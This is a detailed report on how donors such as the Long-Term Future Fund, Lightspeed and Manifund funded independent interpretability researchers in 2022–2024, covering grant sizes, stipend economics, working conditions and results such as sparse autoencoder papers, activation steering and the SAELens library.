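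| Jan 2024 | Chris Mathwin $28,325; anonymous $7,400; Yuxiao Li $45,000 | None |
| Feb 2024 | Keith Wynroe $22,395 | Philip Quirke $61,000 |
| Mar 2024 | Lukas Fluri $37,120; anonymous $275,000; Egg Syntax $55,000 | None |
| Apr 2024 | Timaeus $100,000; Joseph Kwon $40,000; Sviatoslav Chalnev $40,000; Danielle Ensign $60,000 | Oscar Balcells $40,356; Sienka Dounia $8,500 |

Under the strict definition, 29 grants totaled $1,490,749, with a median of $42,460. Under the broad definition, 41 grants totaled $1,883,876, with a median of $40,000. Compared with the earlier period, the typical grant more than doubled under the strict definition but shrank by a sixth under the broad one.

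The growth in total spending is more convincing. Strict grants rose from about $42,000 a month to about $124,000, and broad grants from about $89,000 to about $157,000. Over the same period, the fund's recommendations across all subjects fell from roughly $810,000 a month to $570,000. Interpretability's share rose to between a fifth and a quarter of the total on the strict count and between a quarter and 30% on the broad one. (The ranges allow for uncertainty about whether the fund's total includes April 2024.)

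The strict count probably rose partly because the summaries got longer. The first list usually has one short phrase per grant, while many entries in the second have two or three sentences, so the word "interpretability" is more likely to appear. Cindy Wu's grant is in the strict count only because her summary mentions interpretability work with the research group EleutherAI, near the end of a list of other activities. The broad count depends less on wording, and it still rose by about three quarters.

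Interpretability work can also be missing from a grant's short summary, as Logan Smith's grants show. The Long-Term Future Fund reported that it had paid Smith $40,000 every six months for two years, and described the work on sparse autoencoders that resulted. Only the October 2023 grant has a summary about sparse autoencoders. Two earlier grants were for building language-model tools and for shard theory. The report also highlights a $40,000 grant to Smith under the tools description, which matches the January 2022 entry almost word for word. The broad total includes only the October 2023 grant, so it may leave out much of what the fund spent on the research Smith actually did.

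The same fund made further interpretability grants after April 2024, and copies of its database help to find them. Longterm Wiki's *Year-long stipend to work as the primary maintainer of TransformerLens* (2026) records $90,000 for Bryce Meyer, who had received $50,000 in August 2023 for similar software work. The $90,000 grant isn't in either LTFF list, so it was probably made after April 2024.

The wiki needs checking, though. Longterm Wiki's page on another of Smith's grants, *6 month salary for further pursuing sparse autoencoders for automatic feature finding*, is labelled "confirmed" with 95% confidence, but the automatic check behind that label compared only the recipient and the amount. Smith had received $40,000 several times, so the check could not tell the grants apart and matched the page to a different one, for "SAE-circuits", from the third quarter of 2024. The totals here cover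 only the first four months of 2024, so they exclude that later grant and Meyer's $90,000.

### Lightspeed, Manifund and Open Philanthropy

The Survival and Flourishing Fund published a table of Lightspeed's recipients, and Lightcone did not publish a separate one. Four entries can be identified as interpretability work: $88,900 for Nabeshima, $60,000 for Farnik, $52,000 for Bloom and $50,900 for an entry labelled "Carroll Developmental Interpretability". They total $251,800, but these are recommended amounts, not confirmed payments.

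The table gives little other information. Many rows don't give the project's purpose, only a note that an announcement will follow. "Carey AI Safety Research", for instance, is listed at $191,000 with no description. If that money was for interpretability, it would raise the Lightspeed total by three quarters. Many rows also have a second amount in brackets, such as $31,900 for Carroll and $0 for Carey. This may be the part that Lightspeed had already advanced as a venture grant. The total above uses only the first amounts.

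Four Manifund projects described earlier total $179,000: $143,000 for Timaeus, $25,000 for Bloom, $8,500 for Kunvar Thaman and $2,500 for Neuronpedia. Manifund projects appear only in the broad count because they have whole pages rather than one-line summaries, which makes testing for a single word less useful. Some of Manifund's other small grants were probably for interpretability too.

Open Philanthropy gave Neel Nanda a $70,000 grant, most likely in 2022. Its page on the grant has no date, but Nanda was about to join DeepMind in February 2023. Only 11 of the LTFF's 62 grants were larger than Nanda's. Ten of those paid for several people, a year's work or an organisation, and the other was $75,000 to Thomas Kwa for six months.

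| Funder | Year | Strict count | Broad count | Median, broad | Range, broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTFF | 2022 | 5 grants, $187,849 | 9 grants, $539,191 | $48,000 | $12,990 to $150,000 |
| LTFF | 2023 | 26 grants, $1,265,209 | 39 grants, $1,953,931 | $40,000 | $2,500 to $220,000 |
| LTFF | January to April 2024 | 11 grants, $710,240 | 14 grants, $820,096 | $40,178 | $7,400 to $275,000 |
| Open Philanthropy | Probably 2022 | 1 grant, $70,000 | 1 grant, $70,000 | $70,000 | One grant |
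| Lightspeed | 2023 | 3 grants, $199,800 | 4 grants, $251,800 | $56,000 | $50,900 to $88,900 |
| Manifund | Mostly 2023 | Not applied | 4 grants, $179,000 | $16,750 | $2,500 to $143,000 |
| All | | 46 grants, $2,433,098 | 71 grants, $3,814,018 | $40,356 | $2,500 to $275,000 |

The table lists the undated LTFF grant to Thiergart and MacDiarmid under 2023 because most of the reporting period fell in that year. It has no row for the FTX Future Fund, which was active in 2022, so it may understate funding for that year.

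The totals exclude money that one funder gave another, because adding it could count the same money twice. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's money for the LTFF, for example, may have paid for some of the stipends already in the table. The totals also exclude grants to MATS, even though some of its scholars worked on interpretability. All of this was small compared with university funding. Open Philanthropy's $15.7 million programme is about four times the broad total, although interpretability was only one of its subjects.

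### What a typical grant looked like

Of the LTFF's 62 grants, 43 were between $20,000 and $100,000. Twelve were smaller, mostly for part-time work, short periods of study or computing. Seven were larger than $100,000 and made up 38% of the money. They raise the average to about $53,000, so the median is a better guide to what one person could expect.

Several of the large awards were ordinary stipends for more than one person. A team of four working on dishonesty received $167,480 for six months, or about $42,000 each. Bushnaq, McDougall and Griffin received $125,000, also about $42,000 each.

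Other large awards paid for organisations or programmes. The strict LTFF list has five: Rumbelow's company, Timaeus, operations for Team Shard, a training course in Manila run by Brian Tan's group, and an anonymous research platform that received $275,000. Together they come to $661,460, or 31% of the strict LTFF total. Without them, 37 grants worth $1,501,838 remain, and the median is still $40,000.

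According to Bergal and colleagues, LTFF managers often aimed to pay about 70% of what a person would earn in industry for similar work in the same place, especially when the grantee was new and unproven. By that rule of thumb, $40,000 for six months corresponds to an industry salary of about $114,000 a year.

Managers started from the amount the applicant had asked for, and usually granted it if it was close to the 70% figure. If it wasn't, they were more willing to cut a high request than to raise a low one, so people who asked for little tended to get little. Joshua Reiners received about $4,100 a month and Oscar Balcells about $10,100 a month, each for four months. Some of the variation comes from costs other than living expenses, such as the $10,000 for computing included in Yuxiao Li's $45,000.

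Many researchers received more than one grant, so the amount per grant understates how much each of them received. Bilal Chughtai's two stipends, awarded two months apart, total $90,544. Bloom received $127,000 from three funders in 2023, if the amount Lightspeed recommended was paid in full. The LTFF also paid Jay Bailey $50,000 to join Bloom's project.

### Anonymous and unreported grants

Some LTFF grantees are listed anonymously, and others are not listed at all. The totals above include the anonymous grantees, who received nine of the 42 strict LTFF grants, worth $602,224, or more than a quarter of the money. A single $275,000 grant for a research platform made up nearly half of the $602,224. Nobody can trace the anonymous grantees' later careers from the public record.

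The listed amounts may also be higher than what the Long-Term Future Fund had paid. For May 2023 to March 2024, the fund reported that 25 anonymous grantees had received $790,251, but the 25 anonymous grants it published add up to just over $1 million. The most likely explanation is that the list contains approved amounts, some of which the fund had not yet paid in full.

The unreported grants are a bigger gap. They came to $1.41 million in the first period, and in the second, 13 grantees who received $529,819 in total asked the LTFF to publish nothing about their grants. If interpretability's share of this money was the same as its share of the published grants, the broad total would rise by about $350,000. If all of it went to interpretability, which is very unlikely, the total would rise by $1.94 million.

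The true figure could well be below $350,000. Linchuan Zhang wrote that the fund originally offered anonymity to protect personal privacy or to let people work confidentially on dangerous information. Zhang suspected that some grantees now asked for it just because public funding sources can be annoying. Interpretability researchers usually want to publish, and they have less to hide than someone studying biosecurity weaknesses. But someone who has a job elsewhere, or hopes to join a company that the fund's donors distrust, might still prefer not to be listed.

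The grant cohort is everyone these lists identify by name, so it excludes anonymous grantees. It has 35 members on the strict definition and 55 on the broad one. It includes each member of a named team, and people with several grants count once.

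## Could a researcher live and work on these grants?

The median stipend was close to $40,000 for six months, which was enough for one person to live on in most cities. Many recipients could have earned much more at a technology company, and the stipend came without a pension, an office or any promise of a second one. Only a handful of grantees wrote about the experience in detail, and they complained less about the amount than about slow progress and the lack of colleagues.

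### Seventy per cent of an industry salary

The LTFF's usual benchmark, 70% of industry pay, was a compromise. In the report by Bergal and colleagues, Oliver Habryka explained that much lower stipends would lead many talented people to take the industry job, while higher ones would attract people who wanted money with little supervision and expected to get away with little visible progress. He said a known benchmark also let applicants work out what to ask for without long negotiations.

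Jay Bailey, a software engineer in Brisbane, applied in 2022 for money to study machine learning and spent days deciding how much to request, with no other applications to compare. Bailey's *Reflections on my 5-month alignment upskilling grant* describes giving the fund three figures, equal to 50%, 75% and 100% of Bailey's pay as a contractor. Bailey told the fund not to take the highest seriously and was unsure about accepting the lowest. The fund paid 75%, plus a budget for tutoring and computing. Bailey then published the whole application, including the amounts, to help others decide what to request.

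A reader commenting on *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, the forum copy of the fund's report, asked why grantees were compared with industry when most of them were doing something closer to academic research. One reply was that much of a professor's compensation is prestige, tenure and power over graduate students, while the LTFF could offer only money.

The industry benchmark could therefore mean a raise for someone whose alternative was a university. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher and MATS mentor, told postgraduates and adjunct professors the same in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, a guide he wrote before the 2022 grants. He expected to make about $90,000 that year from independent research on the theory of agency.

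The benchmark also tied a person's stipend more to their previous career than to the research. The LTFF lists a $79,120 grant to Bailey in June 2022 for six months of learning the basics. Joseph Bloom, who had already found circuits in a decision transformer, received $50,000 in February 2023 for six months of research. Bailey's grant included the tutoring and computing, but a senior software engineer's salary probably explains most of the difference.

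After FTX collapsed, Habryka wondered whether the fund should cut stipends substantially. With lower stipends, the fund would lose some talented people but could keep more projects going through the next shock. He was still undecided when the report came out.

### What self-employment costs

Caleb Parikh, who wrote the fund's explanation of its stipends, acknowledged that grantees got no health insurance, office space or administrative support, and often had less financial security than employees. Habryka thought self-employed people should earn roughly 20% to 40% more than employees to make up for insurance, payroll taxes, paperwork and other things an employer would handle.

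Whether the fund added this on top of the 70% makes a large difference. A researcher who could earn $200,000 a year in industry would get 70% of that, which is $140,000 a year or $70,000 for six months. Adding 20% to 40% would raise the yearly figure to between $168,000 and $196,000. Without the addition, $140,000 would be worth about as much as a salary of $100,000 to $117,000, or 50% to 58% of the industry salary.

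Habryka mentioned both principles when explaining Alexander Turner's $220,000 grant, but didn't say how he had combined them. The general procedure Parikh described includes only the 70%, so most grantees probably got no systematic addition to it.

The table shows the same example over six months. The costs are invented round numbers for a single person in an American city, and the tax rate is a rough estimate of federal, state and payroll taxes combined.

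| | Employee on $200,000 a year | Grantee on 70% of that |
|---|---|---|
| Six months' pay | $100,000 | $70,000 |
| Computing | Employer pays | $5,000 |
| Desk, at $300 a month | Employer pays | $1,800 |
| Taxes, at 30% of what remains | $30,000 | $18,960 |
| Health insurance, at $500 a month | Employer pays | $3,000 |
| Left to live on | $70,000 | $41,240 |

The grantee has about $6,900 a month to live on, which is a decent income but 41% less than the employee's, not 30% less. If the funder pays for computing separately, the gap narrows to 36%. The employee would probably also get pension contributions and could usually claim unemployment insurance after losing the job.

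Where the researcher lives can change these figures a lot. Health insurance is a smaller worry in countries with public health care, and some countries exempt certain research grants from income tax. Bailey paid less tax by having AI Safety Support, a non-profit, administer the grant and provide a payment card for the tutoring and computing. The money for those expenses never went to Bailey personally, so it was tax-free.

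Before 2022, rmoehn had already described these costs in *I'm leaving AI alignment*, settling on $5,000 a month, which sounds like a lot to a student but not to a software developer. It had to cover social insurance, time off for accounts and taxes, and savings for periods without funding.

### Stipends beside lab pay

The table converts the grants to yearly rates to make them easier to compare. The third column of figures shows the industry salary each would correspond to if the fund had applied the 70% rule exactly. The last column compares each with $400,000, a figure explained below.

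| Researcher | Grant | Yearly rate | Industry salary implied by 70% | Share of $400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoagy Cunningham | $20,000 for six months | $40,000 | $57,000 | 10% |
| Logan Smith | $40,000 for six months | $80,000 | $114,000 | 20% |
| Joseph Bloom | $50,000 for six months | $100,000 | $143,000 | 25% |
| Alexander Turner | $220,000 for a year | $220,000 | $314,000 | 55% |

Cunningham's grant comes to about $3,300 a month before tax. That is 70% of a $57,000 salary, which would be low for machine-learning work in most rich countries, so the fund probably didn't set the stipend at 70% of a realistic industry salary. Cunningham may have asked for little, and managers were slower to raise a request than to cut one. Turner's rate, at the high end, was more than five times Cunningham's, though the LTFF may never have paid that grant.

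Parikh wrote that some grantees could earn more than $400,000 a year doing similar research at AI labs. He argued from this that the stipends were not extravagant, and guessed that they were also lower than salaries at many established AI safety organisations. A researcher with such an offer who took a stipend at Bloom's rate instead would have given up at least $300,000 a year.

Few of the newcomers had such an offer. Bloom told his funders on Manifund that DeepMind had interviewed him in 2023 and decided not to hire him. His realistic alternatives were another grant or a job at a smaller safety organisation, and Thomas Larsen, who evaluated his LTFF application, doubted he would get such a job. Lab salaries are a much better guide to what funders had to compete with for established researchers than to what a typical first-time grantee gave up.

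### Paying for computing

Independent researchers have to rent the processors that a lab would provide to its employees. In his progress report to Manifund's donors, Bloom estimated that training one sparse autoencoder (SAE) on OpenAI's GPT-2 small could take 12 hours on a machine that cost $3 an hour, or $36. He wanted to train twelve, for a total of $432, which he rounded to about $400.

He called that a lower bound. Researchers seldom get the training settings right the first time, larger models cost more, and studying the features afterwards takes more compute. A researcher who tried five values of the sparsity penalty λ and three SAE sizes in each of GPT-2 small's twelve layers would train 180 SAEs and spend $6,480 before doing any analysis, on a model that was already several years old.

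Bloom had been budgeting $10,000 a year for computing and thought it plausible that he would need two to five times as much. At $50,000, computing would have cost as much as six months' pay at his LTFF rate. He did not ask for more cash. The idea of receiving a large sum to spend on computing stressed him, and he would have preferred access to a shared cluster or credit that he could use only for processors. He also wasn't sure yet that training many more SAEs would speed up the research.

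Other projects spent their money differently. Kunvar Thaman's $8,500 went mainly on processors, while Lucy Farnik, who also worked with SAEs, reported that all her funding went towards her salary.

### Six months at a time

A researcher on a six-month stipend who wanted no gap in pay had to apply for the next one well before the first ran out. The LTFF's median response time was 29 days, so with a typical wait they had to apply about five months in, with only those months' results to show. Some applicants waited much longer. One commented on the fund's April 2023 report that they had applied at the end of April, emailed twice over four months and heard nothing. The fund apologised. To allow for a delay that long, a grantee would have to reapply after two months.

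Applying took little time. Official guidance suggested an hour or two, and Wentworth spent about a day on each application. Applicants had more trouble making plans while they waited, especially in 2023, when the fund was short of money and put some grants on hold.

Some researchers did get their grants renewed. The LTFF's lists show $40,000 for Smith in January 2022, September 2022 and October 2023. Cunningham's two listed grants are a year apart, but the first covered only six months, so Cunningham needed other money, savings or a job in between.

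Bloom was continuously funded for longer, but he had to keep finding new funders. He left a biotechnology start-up in 2022 after receiving a regrant of FTX money to retrain, according to the interview *Joseph Bloom on choosing AI Alignment over bio*. The LTFF gave him a six-month stipend in February 2023. Donors on Manifund then paid for another six months, and Lightspeed for six more.

These payments were larger than the funders' lists suggest. Manifund mentions one grant of $25,000 in its account of its early successes. Bloom's account on the site shows two donations of $25,000 and several small ones, and a withdrawal of the full $51,400. His three grants from 2023 therefore total $153,400, not $127,000, if Lightspeed paid everything its evaluators recommended. That is about $8,500 a month for eighteen months, before taxes and computing. (It also adds $26,400 to the broad total for interpretability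 grants.)

Others stopped when their funding ended. After the LTFF and another fund rejected rmoehn's applications, rmoehn could think of no other promising funder and no alignment organisation that would hire a remote worker. Bailey had decided in advance to leave the field if unable to get a job in it and twice unable to get funding. People who leave are less likely to write about their grants, so the available accounts probably make renewal look easier than it was.

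Short grant terms also favour projects that produce results quickly. Bloom said in the interview that people who do mostly theoretical work can find it hard to get feedback, or even grants. This is less of a problem in interpretability than in most alignment research, because an experiment on a small model may take only days. Even so, Bloom's attempts to find circuits produced several negative results before he published the first result from his Manifund project in October 2023. If he had needed to apply for his next grant that September, he would have had little from the project to show besides those.

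Grants could overlap too. Bailey joined MATS partway through the first LTFF grant and received a separate stipend from it. To avoid being paid twice for the same work, Bailey planned to study for six to eight extra weeks afterwards, and to repay the money only if that proved impossible.

### Working alone

Parikh expected grantees to work full-time, about as intensely as people in organisations. Bailey aimed for 25 hours a week of concentrated study and managed about 20 hours of work, most of it concentrated, with weeks ranging from 15 to 30 hours. Bailey felt guilty about the hours but was happy with the results, which included building a transformer from scratch and getting into MATS. Tutors helped a lot, as did early advice from people at labs, who said much of the mathematics in the original plan could wait.

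Bailey's second grant went less smoothly. After MATS, Bailey decided to move into mechanistic interpretability and applied to the programme again, this time to work under Neel Nanda. *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research*, a sequel to the first account that is mostly about mistakes, describes the two-week trial project that followed. Bailey fell behind a more capable teammate, tried to continue alone and gave up after a few days. Bailey concluded that interpretability research was a poor fit, but had already accepted six months of funding to do it.

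That money was for Bailey to join Bloom's work on decision transformers. The two had planned to collaborate from Melbourne and Brisbane, but Bloom moved to the UK, and it took them a while to find a useful way to work together. Bloom began listing engineering jobs he would otherwise have had to do later, and Bailey did them. Bailey explained the reasoning with invented numbers. If Bloom could do five times as much research as Bailey but only twice as much engineering, they would achieve the most together with Bailey sticking to engineering. Almost all the analysis in their joint post was Bloom's, and Bailey made or improved many of the figures.

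A manager might have arranged this in the first week. On a grant, the two of them had to work it out themselves from opposite sides of the world, which took up part of their six months.

They had met through a shared office. MATS encouraged its scholars to visit the offices run by Lightcone Infrastructure, and Bailey wrote that the project would not have happened without that meeting. Bloom expected to work part-time from an AI safety office in London if one opened. Farnik advertised for help on her grant page, offering to write a precise specification for an experiment that someone newer to the field could code in an afternoon.

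Daniel Tan, who may not have had a grant, also struggled without colleagues. He spent six months on mechanistic interpretability and didn't get very far. He blamed a lack of good mentors and collaborators, and his own self-management and "mediocre research taste". A mentor can help with all of these, so it is hard to tell how much of the trouble comes from isolation and how much from inexperience.

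Researchers disagreed about whether newcomers learned less on their own. Bloom reported that one well-respected alignment researcher thought it plausible that Bloom's project was teaching him more than a job would, but Nanda disagreed. Bloom suggested that independence might suit some people and also help everyone else, because experienced mentors were scarce and people who could manage without one left mentors more time for others. He considered testing this by doing a small project with an organisation and comparing how much he got done.

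He could make that argument partly because he had spent two years at a start-up and could build his own tools. In the interview he said that many people entering the field could not be productive until somebody else supplied something they lacked, such as the reasoning behind a project or the engineering to carry it out, neither of which a stipend provides.

Within months, though, Bloom found a mentor when he joined Nanda's group at MATS, as Farnik did. He turned down the programme's funding and flight reimbursement because he already had enough money. His grants covered his living costs and MATS provided supervision, so he avoided the worst of working alone.

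### The freedom to change direction

Wentworth made the most enthusiastic case for independence, arguing that nobody knew the right way to think about alignment, so the field needed people who were not committed to the plans of senior researchers and existing organisations. An independent researcher could choose the problem, the methods and the goal. The argument fits Wentworth's own subject, the theory of agency, better than interpretability, which by 2023 had common tools and a long list of agreed problems. Even in interpretability, the best methods were changing so quickly that a plan could go out of date within six months.

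Bailey's first application allowed for this by setting aside one large block of time for a subfield to be chosen later. Bailey had expected to spend it on reinforcement learning, but saw that language models were becoming more important and studied transformers instead. Bailey thought MATS would probably have rejected Bailey without that change. Farnik had also planned a fallback. When she found that she couldn't yet interpret a language model's goals, she moved to easier questions, as she had proposed, and studied first how models represent grammar and later how they pass intermediate results from one layer to the next.

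Bloom had no such clause. His donors had paid for research on models trained to act in simple environments, but progress was slow, and other researchers suggested he might need to change course. Meanwhile, SAEs were producing striking results on language models. He asked his two main donors whether he could switch to working on them and also checked with Nanda, and they all agreed. He did not have to submit a new proposal or wait for a committee.

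But nobody was responsible for telling him to switch from decision transformers to language models earlier, either. When DeepMind turned him down, it told him he would probably have worked on language models there. He moved to them a few months later anyway. A job at DeepMind would have got him onto the more productive subject sooner, but he would have had to drop decision transformers, which hardly anyone else was studying.

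## What did the funded researchers produce?

Donors funded Joseph Bloom's research on decision transformers, and their funding led to a software library for training sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Other grants also led to work that their descriptions didn't mention. The best-known results are an early paper on SAEs, a way to steer language models that takes little compute, and software that other interpretability researchers use. For most grants, the funders published no results.

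### An early paper on sparse autoencoders

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues trained SAEs on two small open language models, Pythia-70M (70 million parameters) and Pythia-410M (410 million). They worked mostly on the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to. A training run took less than an hour on one graphics processor.

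The SAEs produced thousands of features, so the team automated the judging. GPT-4 read passages where a feature was active and wrote a short description of the feature. GPT-3.5 then used only that description to predict how active the feature would be on other passages. The feature's score was the correlation between predicted and real activity.

In the early layers, SAE features scored far higher than random directions, the individual numbers in the residual stream, or directions found by two standard statistical methods. The advantage shrank in later layers and almost vanished in the last. Many individual scores were modest. Among the first five features in one layer, a feature for words beginning with W scored 0.55, one for legal terms 0.19 and another −0.11.

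The team also tested whether the features affected the model's behaviour. They gave the model unfinished sentences such as "Alice gave a snack to", where it should name the other person in the story, and edited its activations so that it would answer as if that person had been someone else. To do this, they had to change fewer SAE features than components from principal component analysis, one of the two statistical methods. When they removed a feature that was active on apostrophes, the model became less likely to predict the "s" in words like "let's".

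However, the SAEs lost information. When the team replaced the activations in one layer of Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstruction, the model became clearly worse at predicting the next word. Its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words it is choosing between, rose from 25 to 40.

The LTFF paid for less of this paper than its own report suggests. In that report, Linchuan Zhang wrote that the fund had supported both Logan Smith, who publishes as Logan Riggs, and Hoagy Cunningham for this work. The paper's acknowledgements credit the fund only for supporting Smith, Open Philanthropy for supporting Robert Huben, and the MATS programme for helping Cunningham. Cunningham's LTFF grant, from October 2022, was for six months of research on steganography, so it had probably run out by the spring of 2023.

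In October 2023, after the paper came out, the fund gave Smith, Cunningham and their co-author Aidan Ewart another $84,000 or so between them, mostly to continue the research.

### Was Anthropic's paper worth much more?

Zhang thought the SAE research, by both the independent team and Anthropic, included "some of the most meaningful advances in AI safety and interpretability in 2023". A senior figure in technical AI safety, whom Zhang did not name, strongly objected after Zhang circulated a private draft of the Long-Term Future Fund's report. The critic considered Anthropic's paper much more valuable. The two papers had come out at about the same time, but the critic thought only Anthropic's contained enough evidence to make the method worth extending. Zhang found the argument plausible but not overwhelmingly convincing, and admitted lacking the expertise to settle it.

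Anthropic's paper was Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*. The two teams used nearly the same method in different settings.

| | Independent team | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Published | September 2023 | October 2023 |
| Model studied | Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, with many layers | A transformer with one layer |
| Part of the model | Mostly the residual stream | One block of 512 neurons |
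| Activations used to train an SAE | 5 million to 50 million | 8 billion |
| Main evidence that features make sense | Automated scores | Blinded human ratings and automated scores |
| Information lost in reconstruction | Perplexity rises from 25 to 40 | 21% of the block's contribution to prediction |

The comparison in the last row is unfair because the residual stream carries everything that later layers receive, so errors there do more damage than errors in a single block.

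The objector was right that Anthropic had stronger evidence. A member of its team rated features and neurons without knowing which were which, on a scale where scores above 8 meant quite interpretable. The median feature scored 12 and the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't guess what it represented. Bricken and colleagues also trained an SAE on a copy of their model with its weights shuffled, to check that the features came from what the model had learned. The shuffled model produced many features for single words, but the team could make little sense of the rest.

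The independent team compared its features with random directions but not with features from a randomised model. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a review of 138 SAE studies, reports that one group found automated scores could be about the same for trained and randomised models. The independent team's main measure can therefore be high even when a feature reflects little of what the model has learned.

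But it's harder to believe that Anthropic's paper alone justified further research, because its results came from a one-layer model, far simpler than any language model in practical use. The independent team's work was more informative about whether SAEs worked on a model with several layers.

In *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, a member of the independent team described the two papers as a form of replication of each other, since both teams had found interpretable features in different models and in different parts of them. The independent team had started from an interim report by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, and Anthropic's researchers described their approach as similar to it. One reader saw this as a case of multiple discovery, in which many teams were racing for easy results and no single team was essential.

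Later researchers drew on both papers. Lamsiyah and colleagues credit them jointly with establishing useful feature decompositions in transformers. In 2024 Anthropic trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. A member of the independent team wrote in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* that their design was almost identical to the one both teams had used the year before. Because Anthropic's 2023 paper followed the independent one within weeks, nobody can say how much of this research the independent paper would have inspired alone. Zhang's high estimate still looks right as a judgment of influence, provided the two teams share the credit.

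### What later tests found

The two papers were influential, but later doubts about the usefulness of SAEs apply to both. Neither team had shown that SAEs did a practical task better than the best simple alternative.

Lewis Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran such a comparison and published negative results in 2025. Two of their co-authors, Neel Nanda and Callum McDougall, had received grants counted in the broad total. The team trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts to detect harmful requests, including those disguised by jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's refusals. They tested the classifiers on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks not in the training set.

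The simple alternative was a linear probe, a classifier trained on labelled examples to read one property directly from a model's activations. It was almost perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts. A classifier that used one SAE feature couldn't fit the training examples. One that used about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Linear probes trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations also did worse, which suggests that the SAE had lost information needed for the task.

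Lewis Smith and colleagues at DeepMind gave basic SAE research a lower priority and speculated that the field had over-invested in it. They still expected SAEs to help researchers explore puzzling behaviour in models. They had used an SAE to discover that their harmful and harmless examples differed in irrelevant ways, such as ending in brackets, and they fixed the data before running the comparison.

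SAEs may also fail to find the features that a model uses. Researchers can't check this directly in a language model because nobody has a list of the true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) instead tested SAEs on artificial data built from known features. Three of four leading SAE designs reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the features, so an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well without finding most of the features that produced them.

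The independent team, Cunningham and colleagues, had reported a hint of this problem in 2023. Making an SAE sparser makes its reconstruction less accurate, and the team looked for a point where this trade-off suddenly got worse, which might have marked the natural number of active features. They found only a smooth curve, which they took as some evidence that there is no single correct way to split up the activations. They had hoped that SAEs would be a step towards a complete list of a model's features, which could be used to guarantee that the model would not deceive people, but this now looks much less likely.

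Cunningham continued to work on judging features. By August 2024 Cunningham was at Anthropic and had co-written a note for its *Circuits Updates* (2024) on how to measure the interpretability of features.

### Steering a model by adding a vector

Alexander Turner's team used its $115,411 from the LTFF to study how to control a network by changing its activations. The money covered five people's stipends, travel and office space. Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid, two members of the team, then used their $40,000 grant to turn the resulting blog posts into papers with the help of outside writers. By the time of the fund's 2024 report, two papers were online, but Zhang believed no journal or conference had published them yet.

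One was Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. The method needs only two short prompts with opposite meanings, such as "Love" and "Hate":

1. Run the model on each prompt and record the activations at one layer, *h*₊ for "Love" and *h*₋ for "Hate".
2. Subtract one from the other to get a steering vector, *h*₊ − *h*₋.
3. Run the model on the user's text and add a multiple of the vector to the activations *h* at the same layer, so that *h* becomes *h* + *c*(*h*₊ − *h*₋).

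The number *c* sets the strength of the effect. Given the prompt "I hate you because", the steered model produced "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." The researchers chose the most striking of three attempts for examples like this, but they also tested the effect more systematically. When they added a vector for weddings at the best layer, GPT-2 XL wrote about weddings more than 90% of the time, compared with about 2% normally.

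The effects were smaller on standard tests of tone. The table shows some results for two larger models, OPT and Llama 3. Lower toxicity is better, as is a higher share of negative film reviews that the model continued in a positive tone. Disfluency measures how unnatural the text is.

| Test | Model | Without steering | With steering | Change in disfluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | OPT | 0.134 | 0.112 | 8.9 to 13.8 |
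| Toxicity | Llama 3 | 0.114 | 0.108 | 6.3 to 6.7 |
| Negative to positive | OPT | 44.5% | 56.4% | 9.4 to 21.0 |
| Negative to positive | Llama 3 | 41.7% | 66.9% | 6.1 to 15.2 |

Steering worked, but it often made the writing worse. It also required choosing a layer and a strength for each vector, and some vectors failed. The method takes little compute and effort, because it involves no training and the team found most of its example prompt pairs within minutes. The results are also evidence about how models represent concepts. If adding a direction reliably produces more talk of love, the model probably uses that direction, or something close to it, to represent love.

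Turner and colleagues presented their work in a way that gives some support to the fund's worry that better steering might speed up the development of more capable models. They opened the paper by arguing that language models have abilities that prompts don't fully bring out, and offered steering as a way to reach them. Their experiments, however, showed no general gain in ability. Adding the wedding vector barely changed the model's answers to unrelated factual questions, and the team did not test its effect on reasoning. They also doubted that steering could teach a model a new skill. On this evidence, the grant probably did little to speed up that development. Zhang pointed out that the same worry applies to training with human feedback, which has been far more important commercially.

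Oliver Habryka had called steering an "obvious thing to try that could maybe help", and other researchers were trying similar things. One group independently developed a method for making models more truthful by changing their activations. Turner also co-wrote a follow-up paper on steering Llama 2, presented at a major language-processing conference in 2024. *Angular Steering* (2025) and *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) both cite the team's research.

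A later test compared a close relative of this method with SAEs, which the LTFF had also supported. The task was to make a model answer in a chosen language, and the score combined use of that language with the relevance of the answer. Researchers computed one steering vector directly from the average difference between two sets of activations, and another from SAE features. The simpler, direct vector scored 84.5 and the SAE vector 42.3. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that the two vectors acted on different layers, so the SAE may not explain the whole gap.

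### Software for other researchers

Bloom's library began with a project that went slowly. He told his Manifund donors about two main results from his first months on the grant. First, he and Jay Bailey found and manipulated a decision transformer's internal representation of its surroundings, a simple grid. Then he and Matthew Watkins showed that a language model's internal representation of a word contains information about its spelling. When they deleted a letter from this representation, the model tended to name a later letter from the same word instead. Although they had found the spelling information, they still couldn't fully predict the effects of changing it.

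Neither post was especially popular on LessWrong, and Bloom didn't feel he could claim that "we moved the needle on alignment or mechanistic interpretability much". He had chosen decision transformers partly because he expected language models to be harder to interpret than they turned out to be. He did think he had developed significantly as a researcher, and said the code or the insights might still prove valuable.

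Bloom then switched to SAEs and needed better software to train them. Neither his LTFF stipend nor his Manifund grant had been for building a library, but he combined and extended several open-source libraries into one, which he used on GPT-2 small and other models. It later became SAELens, a public library for training and studying SAEs.

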